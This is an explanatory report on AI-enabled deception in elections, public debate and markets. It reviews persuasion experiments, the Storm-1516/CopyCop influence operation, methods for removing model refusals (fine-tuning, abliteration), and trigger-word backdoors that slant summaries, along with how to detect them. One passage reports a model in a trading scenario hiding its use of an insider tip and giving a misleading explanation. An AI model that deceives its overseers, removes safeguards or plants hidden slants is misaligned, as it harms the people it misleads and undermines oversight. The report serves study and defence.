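# Deliberate deception by AI systems as a means of influencing elections, public debate and markets

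## What deliberate deception by AI is, and how it could change a vote, a debate or a price

Deliberate deception by AI is the use of an AI system to make people believe something false, usually to change how they vote, what they say in public or what they buy and sell. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online in which a supposed former student, probably AI-generated, falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Independent researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that has long produced fake whistleblower videos.

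Influence operations, which are organised efforts to shape opinion while hiding who is behind them, are older than AI. Russia has run several in American elections that relied mainly on people. In 2016 it used a false persona to place articles in independent news sites, in 2020 it recruited freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for, and in 2024 it secretly paid right-leaning influencers. AI lowers the cost of such work and adds new forms of it. One operator can now fabricate a witness or hold thousands of separate conversations at once. The evidence on whether any of this changes what people do is often strong in experiments but much weaker in real elections and markets.

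### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and selective truth

Persuasion, the widest of these terms, covers any attempt to change a person's belief or behaviour, honest or not. A candidate who shows voters what her opponent's tax plan would cost is persuading them, and so is a financial adviser who sets out the fees on two funds and recommends the cheaper one. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call this benign sort "rational persuasion", in which the persuader's aim is open and the listener changes her mind only if the evidence holds up when she examines it.

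Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. A campaign chatbot manipulates a voter if it tells her that her family will be ashamed of her for voting the wrong way. A sales chatbot manipulates an investor if it plays on his fear of being left behind until he buys without looking at the accounts. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they stress trickery, pressure or the bypassing of reason. One influential account makes secrecy the essential feature. This fits a chatbot with concealed instructions but excludes nagging and guilt trips, which the target will almost certainly notice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in AI, says more cautiously that manipulation is often covert. It is therefore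 better to treat secrecy as something that makes manipulation harder to resist than as part of the definition.

Deception is a kind of manipulation that deliberately causes someone to hold a false belief. In the same weeks as the Talarico video, a fake newscast used the name and photograph of a former intern to attack Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio. She told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up" (*Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, target Senate races*, 95.5 WSB, 2026). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives a hypothetical financial example in which a woman who wants a man to buy shares in Cadbury gets a friend he trusts to tell him, falsely, that Kraft is about to bid for the company.

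Three points in that encyclopedia entry matter for AI. "Deceive" is a success verb, so a forged video that nobody believes is only an attempt to deceive. On some definitions, keeping a false belief alive counts as much as planting one, which would cover feeding rumours to people who already accept them. Some philosophers also hold that a speaker can deceive without knowing or caring whether a claim is true, which fairly describes many people who spread stories for money.

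A deceiver can also mislead using only true statements, by choosing what to say and what to leave out, which is called selective truth or paltering. Checking each statement separately will find nothing wrong. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering from passively leaving out relevant information, because the palterer actively uses true statements to create a wrong impression. The standard political example is Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", which was accurate in the present tense but meant to make listeners believe there had never been one. In business, the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014) describes the practice among negotiators. A chatbot might do the same by telling a customer that a fund has beaten the market three years running without adding that the manager responsible has just left.

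Real cases can mix these. The Republican Party's Senate campaign arm ran an advertisement in which a computer-altered Talarico recites social media posts to camera. He did write the posts, years ago, but the performance is fake. The words "AI-generated" appear in the advertisement, according to the Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. Whether it deceives anyone depends on whether viewers notice the label and on what they believe about Talarico afterwards.

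### Who intends the deception

A language model is an AI system that has learned from a very large amount of text and can write replies. A chatbot is a language model that people converse with. Whoever runs a chatbot can steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that applies to every conversation and that the user normally never sees. A system prompt may set a polite tone, rule out a topic or tell the chatbot to favour one candidate. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, system prompts gave the model a goal that it did not reveal to participants. A developer can also change a model's behaviour through post-training, which means training the finished model further so that the new behaviour remains even without a system prompt. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as posting, browsing or trading, with little human direction. Agents can spread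 falsehoods and can also act on falsehoods that somebody else has planted.

People often confuse three kinds of deception involving AI. In the first, a person uses AI to deceive, as Storm-1516 apparently did. In the second, a company slants a chatbot that many people already rely on, perhaps towards a party or its own investment products. The users came for help and have no reason to think anyone is trying to influence them. In the third, a model misleads without anyone telling it to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with the old attempts to teach apes language, describes an example. Researchers gave a model a fictional stock portfolio to manage, an email from a manager pressing for better results, and an insider tip. When the model later had to explain its trades, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit to using the tip, and then gave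 an explanation designed not to raise suspicion.

Deception is harder to identify when nobody has told the model to deceive. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of how language models respond to harmless questions, counts a model as deceptive when it deliberately hides or invents facts so that someone will believe something the model itself takes to be false. Applying this definition requires knowing what the model believes and intends, and both are hard to observe. When a person or a company orders the deception, the intention is theirs, and the model need not have any. The subject here is directed deception, by outside operators and by the companies that run chatbots. Models that mislead unprompted appear only where they show what is possible.

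### The chain from message to action

Every attempt has to complete the same chain. Someone produces a message, the message reaches a person, the person believes it, and the belief leads to a vote, a post or a trade. Political scientists have long separated receiving a message from accepting it, following John Zaller's work of 1992. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply the distinction to chatbots and point out that almost all earlier research had measured acceptance alone. The chain can be written as a product:

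*people changed = people targeted × share reached × average effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts*

Production has no separate term because it is now the cheap part. A conversation cost Chen and colleagues about five cents in computing. Finding people willing to have one was harder. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar to anyone who would talk to a chatbot about a political issue. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 typed at least two messages. The table applies that rate to half of American adults, alongside the researchers' estimate for an ordinary unskippable video advertisement.

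| | Chatbot, recruiting through paid Meta ads | Unskippable YouTube ad |
|---|---|---|
| People targeted | 130 million | 42 million |
| Share reached | 0.88% | all, by assumption |
| Immediate effect on those reached | 13 percentage points | 0.13 percentage points |
| Share of the effect left after about a month | 5/13, or 38% | 5/13, or 38% |
| People changed | about 57,000 | about 21,000 |

The two methods have almost the same effect per person targeted, about 0.04 and 0.05 percentage points. The chatbot has a large effect on the few people who talk to it, while the advertisement reaches everyone but has a very small effect on each person. Because the terms multiply, a hundredfold advantage in one is cancelled if another is a hundred times smaller.

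The result also depends on a weak estimate of the advertisement's effect. The table uses 1% of the effect the researchers measured in a survey, a discount taken from the most pessimistic of the twelve experts they consulted. The median expert said 14%. With that figure, the advertisement would persuade about 294,000 people, far more than the chatbot, even though the chatbot's effect was not discounted. The researchers call the people in the bottom row votes, but their surveys measured support for a policy on college tuition, and the calculation doesn't account for whether a change of opinion changes a vote. The terms in the calculation also depend on each other. The paid survey-takers engaged more readily with the chatbot than the people who arrived through Meta did, so the effect measured on survey-takers may be too high for people from Meta.

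Chatbots have since become more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that they roughly matched campaign advertisements among people who saw either one. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which reports two later survey experiments with seven newer models, the chatbots were more persuasive than the advertisements. That raises the third term but doesn't reach the 99% who scroll past. A company that slants its own popular chatbot doesn't have this problem because its users start the conversation themselves, so even a slight effect per person could add up.

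Large reach proves little by itself, as the Texas race shows. Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat since 1988 to win a Senate election in the state (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). The video may still have had an effect, but nobody knows what his margin would have been without it.

The importance of each term also depends on the setting. A false belief about a candidate has to last until the voter casts a ballot. A false belief about a company may need to last only minutes if whoever spread it has already placed a trade. Prices respond to the amount of money traded rather than the number of people trading, so one deceived fund manager can affect a price more than thousands of deceived small savers.

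### How to read the experiments

Most figures on AI persuasion come from survey experiments. Researchers pay participants, randomly assign each to a message, a conversation or something irrelevant, and then question them. Because the groups are formed by chance, a clear difference between their answers is very probably due to the message. In December 2024, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,198 people to three groups. One group watched an unrelated video, another watched a teacher argue that undocumented immigrants should pay in-state college tuition, and the third discussed the question with a chatbot that argued the same side. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. Some participants believed the chatbot was a person because it said it was, but this made no detectable difference.

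Such a study shows what a message can do to someone who pays attention to it. Participants had to watch the video and were told to watch carefully. At home, people look away or hear the other side an hour later. This is why the twelve experts expected real advertisements to achieve much less than the survey suggested. Their estimates were guesses, though, and ranged from 1% to 60%, so they agreed that the effect would be smaller but not on its size.

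A field experiment also assigns people at random, but it reaches them during their ordinary use of a product or medium, where they are free to ignore the message. Its results are a better guide to real campaigns but are harder to obtain. Detecting small effects requires very large samples, and because ballots are secret, researchers often have to ask people what they think instead. The Meta advertisements were a field test of reach only, with no comparison group and no measurement of opinion afterwards.

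Studies report results in two main units. A percentage point (pp) is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 45% is 5 pp, although it is also a relative increase of one eighth. An effect of 13 pp means that 13 more people in every hundred supported the policy than in the comparison group. More than 13 may have changed their minds, since some may have moved the other way. Many studies instead ask for opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, where 5 pp means that the average answer moved five points.

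The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers are spread, and dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have an SD of 25, a five-point shift is 0.2 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it.

### What an operator can aim at

The obvious target of deception is what people believe, such as what a voter thinks of a candidate or an investor thinks of a company. A second target is people's impression of what others think. Fake accounts that all take the same view can make it look popular, and people may then change what they say in public without changing their minds about the facts. A third is the web pages and posts from which search engines and AI systems draw their answers. The morning after the Talarico video appeared, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating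 its accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A fourth is trading software that buys or sells based on news and other text, so a forged report can move a price before any person has read it.

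## How a language model is instructed or trained to mislead

Whatever the aim, an operator first needs a model that will mislead people and do it well. Commercial models argue well but refuse some requests, while a model that refuses nothing may be unconvincing. Operators' methods range from writing a system prompt, which takes minutes, to retraining a model so that it slants its answers only when a certain name comes up.

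Most of the evidence on these methods comes from studies of persuasion, not deception. Researchers told models to change people's minds, then checked how many of the models' claims were false. The false claims were mostly a side effect. But an operator who knows that the method produces them and uses it anyway is still deceiving people, on the view that a speaker can deceive without caring whether a claim is true.

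### Writing the instructions

The easiest method is to tell the model what to do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. In each conversation, a model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 0 to 100 scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

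The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight sets of instructions. One simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others described techniques from research on campaigning, such as storytelling, appealing to the listener's own moral values, or deep canvassing, which means drawing out a person's views before arguing. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction.

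In one arm of the study, the researchers told a model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary instruction to use facts. It was also 0.7 percentage points less persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling a model to make things up therefore seems to add little persuasive power. But the instruction barely changed what the model said, so this is a weak test of what a thoroughly dishonest model could do.

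Telling the model about the listener also helped little. The researchers tried adding each person's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt, and training on details such as age, ideology and party. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 pp on average and never more than 1 pp. The comparison measures only the value of having this information in advance, because a model without it can still tailor its replies to what the person types.

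### Training a model to persuade

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further to imitate chosen examples. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The fine-tuning added 0.26 percentage points to the models' persuasive effect, an increase not statistically distinguishable from zero.

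A reward model did much better. This second model scores possible replies by how much each is likely to change the listener's mind. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to do this, using 56,283 earlier conversations in which they had measured how far each person's opinion moved. In the new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This added 2.32 percentage points to the opinion shift produced by the open-weight models. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, the shift rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

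The gain for commercial models was smaller, averaging about 0.6 percentage points. The researchers suggest that these models give more uniform replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. They also think their figures understate the method's effect, because the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions.

They conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. They are right about the computing power, but the reward model was itself a commercial model, trained on data from tens of thousands of paid participants whose opinions the researchers had measured before and after, and few operators have such data. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) released only 24 example transcripts from the later experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, partly because transcripts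 labelled with their effect on opinion could be used to train persuasive models.

Developers can also make a model more persuasive through ordinary updates. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. Training a model with a hundred times more computing power would add only 3.2 points, by the 2025 study's estimate.

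Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) reached a different result on fine-tuning in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages, first on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, then on persuasive arguments, and finally by preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two texts. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read neutral texts, texts from the model at one of the three stages, or texts from GPT-4. Everyone read about the same ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny or enlarge the Supreme Court, and the models tailored their texts to each reader.

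On the study's scale, opinion moved by 0.056 after the neutral texts and by 0.103 after texts from the conspiracy-trained model. Adding persuasive arguments to the training raised the shift to 0.178, a gain of 0.30 SD. Preference optimisation produced no detectable further improvement (0.185), perhaps because it reused the same data. GPT-4, at 0.055, did no better than the neutral texts.

The two studies may not conflict on fine-tuning. The models in the 2025 study had already learned to hold a conversation, whereas the French team's comparison model had only been trained to write conspiracy web pages, so in the French study, training on arguments may mostly have taught the model to argue at all. The French study also deserves less weight because the team did not preregister it and the data broke several assumptions of the planned analysis. A follow-up analysis found GPT-4 much more persuasive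 than the neutral texts for people with a typical starting opinion, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical averages. GPT-4's failure is also odd because the 2025 study's figures imply that a single 200-word message from the newer GPT-4o moved people by about 7 percentage points.

### Why the more persuasive models were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also extracted 466,769 checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations and used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of each. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to lower that share.

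| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 pp (all models) | −16 pp (GPT-4o, March 2025) |
| Reward model, open-weight models | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 pp (not significant) | +4.9 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version against August 2024 | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Instruction to use made-up information | −0.7 pp (not significant) | −2.5 pp |

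The likely link is the number of claims. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between conditions. A model that has to keep producing specific claims seems to run out of accurate ones. It made false claims even though the instruction asked for high-quality evidence.

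Inaccurate claims did not appear to explain the persuasion, because conditions with more of them were no more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. This fits the result for the model told to make things up.

The researchers then selected the conversations in which the combination of model, instructions and training was expected to be most persuasive. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 percentage points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Each conversation contained 22 claims on average, of which about 30% were inaccurate. This amounts to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with roughly one in the average condition.

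These figures don't count deception through the selective use of true claims, because the checker rated claims one at a time. An instruction to supply supporting evidence encourages this kind of deception.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues help explain why this works. In them, 6,923 people had text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

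| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants (132) | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| The same debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

In the experiments with laypeople and debaters, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. But the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People rated its arguments as weaker and said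 they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them also fell, but only by about half as much.

This suggests that the AI was more persuasive because it made more claims, and that it had no special insight into its listeners. Across all human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and people. The experiment doesn't fully settle the cause, because the limits changed both the length and speed of replies, and shortening a reply removes more than facts. The chat software also stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited, so a real campaign worker with ready answers might close part of the gap.

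If volume is the cause, the advantage should shrink wherever messages have to be short. A fake account posting 50 words at a time would be about as persuasive as a skilled person, and would appeal mainly because it is cheaper. A chatbot that people consult at length would keep the full advantage.

In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. The experiment measured actual donations, but participants were giving away money they had only just received.

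These effects faded over the following months. In September 2026, the researchers questioned people again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

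### Removing a model's refusals

The commercial models in these studies argued for whichever side they were given, so refusals do not prevent one-sided persuasion. Refusals matter for cruder requests, such as fabricating a scandal, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them by training it on a small set of examples or by abliteration, which finds the internal pattern behind refusals and edits the model to suppress it. Dalmiere and colleagues began with a model that someone had already altered this way. It still refused when they asked it to make text more persuasive, and complied only after training on conspiracy material.

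Models with weakened safeguards are easy to find. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 collections of model files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, whose descriptions suggested weakened safeguards. The count may include models that still refuse requests, because the search terms included "roleplay". The collections had at least 43 million downloads in total, though one person may download a model many times. In a test with 50 prompts, including requests for election disinformation, 20 altered models complied with an average of 80.0%, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models. Larger models were not consistently more compliant. An earlier team had removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

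The best-documented operator to run its own altered models is CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, which researchers connected to the Talarico video. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the cybersecurity company Recorded Future attributes more than 300 new websites in 2025 to the group and judges it very likely that the group runs uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. The company believes that John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, runs the sites. Dougan showed French television a script that calls software for running models locally. He also told a Moscow meeting in January 2025 that he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on. It is unknown whether he got them or whether the training worked.

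According to the US Treasury, the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise built the private server to avoid foreign hosting services that would block its work. It did so with money and direction from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

This limits what safeguards in commercial models can do. A company that runs its own model can look for misuse and close accounts, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers state propaganda institutions among other actors. But the company can't see what happens on a server in Moscow, and no later update will restore the refusals in a copy someone has already altered.

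CopyCop's sites published articles containing the model's replies to its operators, including a statement that its knowledge cutoff was January 2023 and a request for clearer instructions. Recorded Future thinks that removing the models' refusals may have made them worse at following instructions. Sokhansanj found little sign of such damage, as only about 3% of the altered models' responses failed or made no sense. Both could be right, because a site that publishes thousands of articles without an editor will publish some mistakes even if they are rare. A better open-weight model or an editor would prevent most of them.

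CopyCop's known use of language models also differs greatly from the experiments. The group mostly uses them to rewrite real news articles, which makes its sites look like working newspapers until it needs somewhere to place a fabricated story. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had published only rewritten articles by the time of the report. Nobody has shown the group using a reward model or holding persuasive conversations, so the percentage-point effects measured in surveys are not evidence of its influence.

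### A slant that appears only for certain names

An operator may instead want to influence the users of somebody else's model. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) showed how to train a model to slant its output only when the input contained a chosen word. They worked mainly with a small model that summarised news articles. During training, a second model judged whether each summary was positive. Training rewarded positive summaries when the article contained the chosen word, and accurate, ordinary ones when it didn't.

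One article described the old shale mines of West Lothian in Scotland. The ordinary model's summary covered the area's remaining mining communities, while the slanted model's summary, produced with the trigger word in the text, described "a strong sense of optimism about the future". Across the test articles, the share of summaries that the second model classified as positive rose from 41% to 65% when the trigger was present and stayed at about 40% when it wasn't. A standard measure of overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2, so routine quality checks would probably have missed the change.

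The slant also spread to a clean model trained on data that a slanted model had written, raising its share of positive summaries by 12.5 percentage points on texts with the trigger. Retraining a slanted summariser on clean data still left 3.6 percentage points of the slant. A company that builds its product on a model or dataset it found online could therefore inherit the slant.

These models were tiny by current standards, their output was often clumsy, and the researchers did not test whether readers believed it. A company that runs a chatbot can now get the same effect with one line in a system prompt. Training is still useful to someone who wants the slant to persist when other people download the model and run it with their own prompts.

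Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also proposed a way to detect it without access to the model's inner workings. The tester inserts different names into the same set of texts and measures how much each one changes the output. In a trial with 40 company names, the method identified the trigger, "Twitter", in all three slanted models. An operator can train a model to evade this test, but only by weakening the slant. The test also works only if the trigger is on the list of names, and each additional name requires running all the texts again.

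## Whether falsehoods persuade better than facts

Someone arguing for a true claim usually has more and better evidence, but someone willing to lie can invent whatever would be most convincing. If the advantage in evidence is larger, honest chatbots should win over more people than equally capable dishonest ones. Otherwise, better models help liars at least as much as anyone else.

The experiments on political issues can't settle whether falsehoods persuade better than facts. The more persuasive models made more false claims, but they were arguing about policies, where neither side was simply true. A fair test would have the same model argue both for and against claims that are either true or false.

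### The same model on both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes, and the participant rated it again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

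The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to remove almost all its refusals. The researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. The model raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when promoting it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance.

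The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, and its safeguards made almost no difference. The model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to, and its effects were about the same as in the first experiment. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied several pieces of fabricated evidence.

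The third experiment told the ordinary model to use only accurate claims, and the fourth tried newer models from four companies.

| Model | Belief change when promoting the theory | Belief change when debunking it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
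| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The last column covers only specific, checkable claims that supported the side the model was arguing for. A second AI system with web access scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring below 40 as false. The models made false claims much less often when debunking, at 11.8% of claims for the GPT-4o without safeguards and 4.5% for the standard one.

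Among the newer models, those that made more false claims were not consistently more persuasive. Nearly nine in ten of Gemini's claims were false, compared with four in ten of Claude's, yet Claude's persuasive effect was larger. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three models, which differ in many other ways, but it agrees with the earlier finding that telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

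In the first experiment, large shifts were more common toward the truth, a difference not visible in the averages. Debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because participants started at 55 on average, which left more of them room to fall 40 points than to rise 40.

Some people were much easier to persuade than others. Those who trusted AI more shifted their views further in both directions, while frequent users of AI shifted theirs less. Political identification, age, race and religiosity were not reliably linked to the size of the shift.

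GPT-4o is two years old, and newer models have replaced those in the fourth experiment, which were among the most capable available at the time. The models in that experiment generally had larger effects than GPT-4o in both directions, so there is no sign that better models favour the truth by default.

### What the listener already knows

Truth may have had no advantage on average because the participants were undecided. People who know little about a subject can't easily tell a real fact from an invented one.

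Jones, Wong and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and got about half of them right. They then discussed some of their answers with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. On the questions where participants had been least confident, the model talked them into a false answer 82% of the time and a true one 76% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

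The result was different for the questions where people had been most confident. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before participants had any experience of the model, it persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. This comparison was exploratory. A third experiment did not find the same gap in first conversations, but did find one across the first four conversations when participants never learned the correct answers (81% against 48%). The gap disappeared when the model stated an answer without arguing for it, which suggests that people caught false answers by discussing them rather than because the answers looked implausible from the start.

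A later experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders, again on questions where people felt sure of their answers. The humans succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5's figures were 78% and 63%, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Language models may lie better than people do, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant either.

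*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result, although its main figures appear to show the opposite. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards an assigned answer. Without a persuader, they got 70.2% right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, raised this by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones.

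People had many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, so the fall being larger than the rise does not show that lies worked better. The table therefore divides each change by the number of answers that could have changed.

| Persuader | Share of wrong answers corrected | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 of 29.8, or 41% | 15.1 of 70.2, or 22% |
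| DeepSeek v3 | 8.3 of 24.7, or 34% | 17.5 of 75.3, or 23% |
| Paid human persuaders | 7.8 of 29.8, or 26% | 7.8 of 70.2, or 11% |

By this measure, truth was 1.5 to 2.5 times as persuasive as falsehood. The comparison probably overstates truth's advantage somewhat, because many people with wrong answers may have been guessing and therefore easy to persuade. The DeepSeek row comes from a second study, which replaced questions about future events with questions on finance and conspiracy theories.

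Over the ten questions, Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers also fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success with correct answers showed no clear decline. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments were less likely to go along with it afterwards (60.5% of the time, against 72.6%), but human persuaders saw no such drop.

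A dishonest chatbot should therefore be most persuasive in a single conversation about something its target knows little about, such as a candidate for a minor office or the accounts of a small company.

### Corrections and public posts

Costello and colleagues could not ethically leave participants believing what the chatbot had told them, so after each conversation that promoted a theory, they explained that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. This lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving participants less convinced than before they used the chatbot. The person who had become 99% confident in the theory about chemicals from aircraft ended at 10%.

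Few real victims would get a correction as good as the one in the experiment, which came within minutes, addressed exactly what each person had heard and began with an admission that they had probably been misled. The final rating came straight afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the false beliefs returned later.

An earlier study in *Science*, by some of the same researchers, also provides evidence that chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In June 2026 the journal attached an expression of concern to the study over a data error. Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026) reports that the researchers found the error themselves and say the main conclusion still holds. Uko's *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (2026) describes a newer study, which suggests that factual conversations also work on conspiracy theories that are still emerging. Such theories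 are a harder test of honest persuasion because there has been less time to gather evidence against them.

The truth's clearest advantage was in what people said they would post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to post it. After debunking, the share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. After promotion, the share willing to post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically clear.

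The size of the change in beliefs doesn't explain this, because promotion and debunking had moved beliefs about equally far. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, converts may spread a false story less than an operator hopes, though an operator with its own fake accounts doesn't need them to. But the posts were hypothetical, and people may be less careful on a real platform.

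### Telling a model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by almost two thirds, from 11.9 points to 4.55, but it remained about as effective at debunking them.

The instruction weakened the effect in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory. It began setting out accurate facts and often ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory as instructed, its case was less convincing without inventions, and the effect was 64% of the standard model's.

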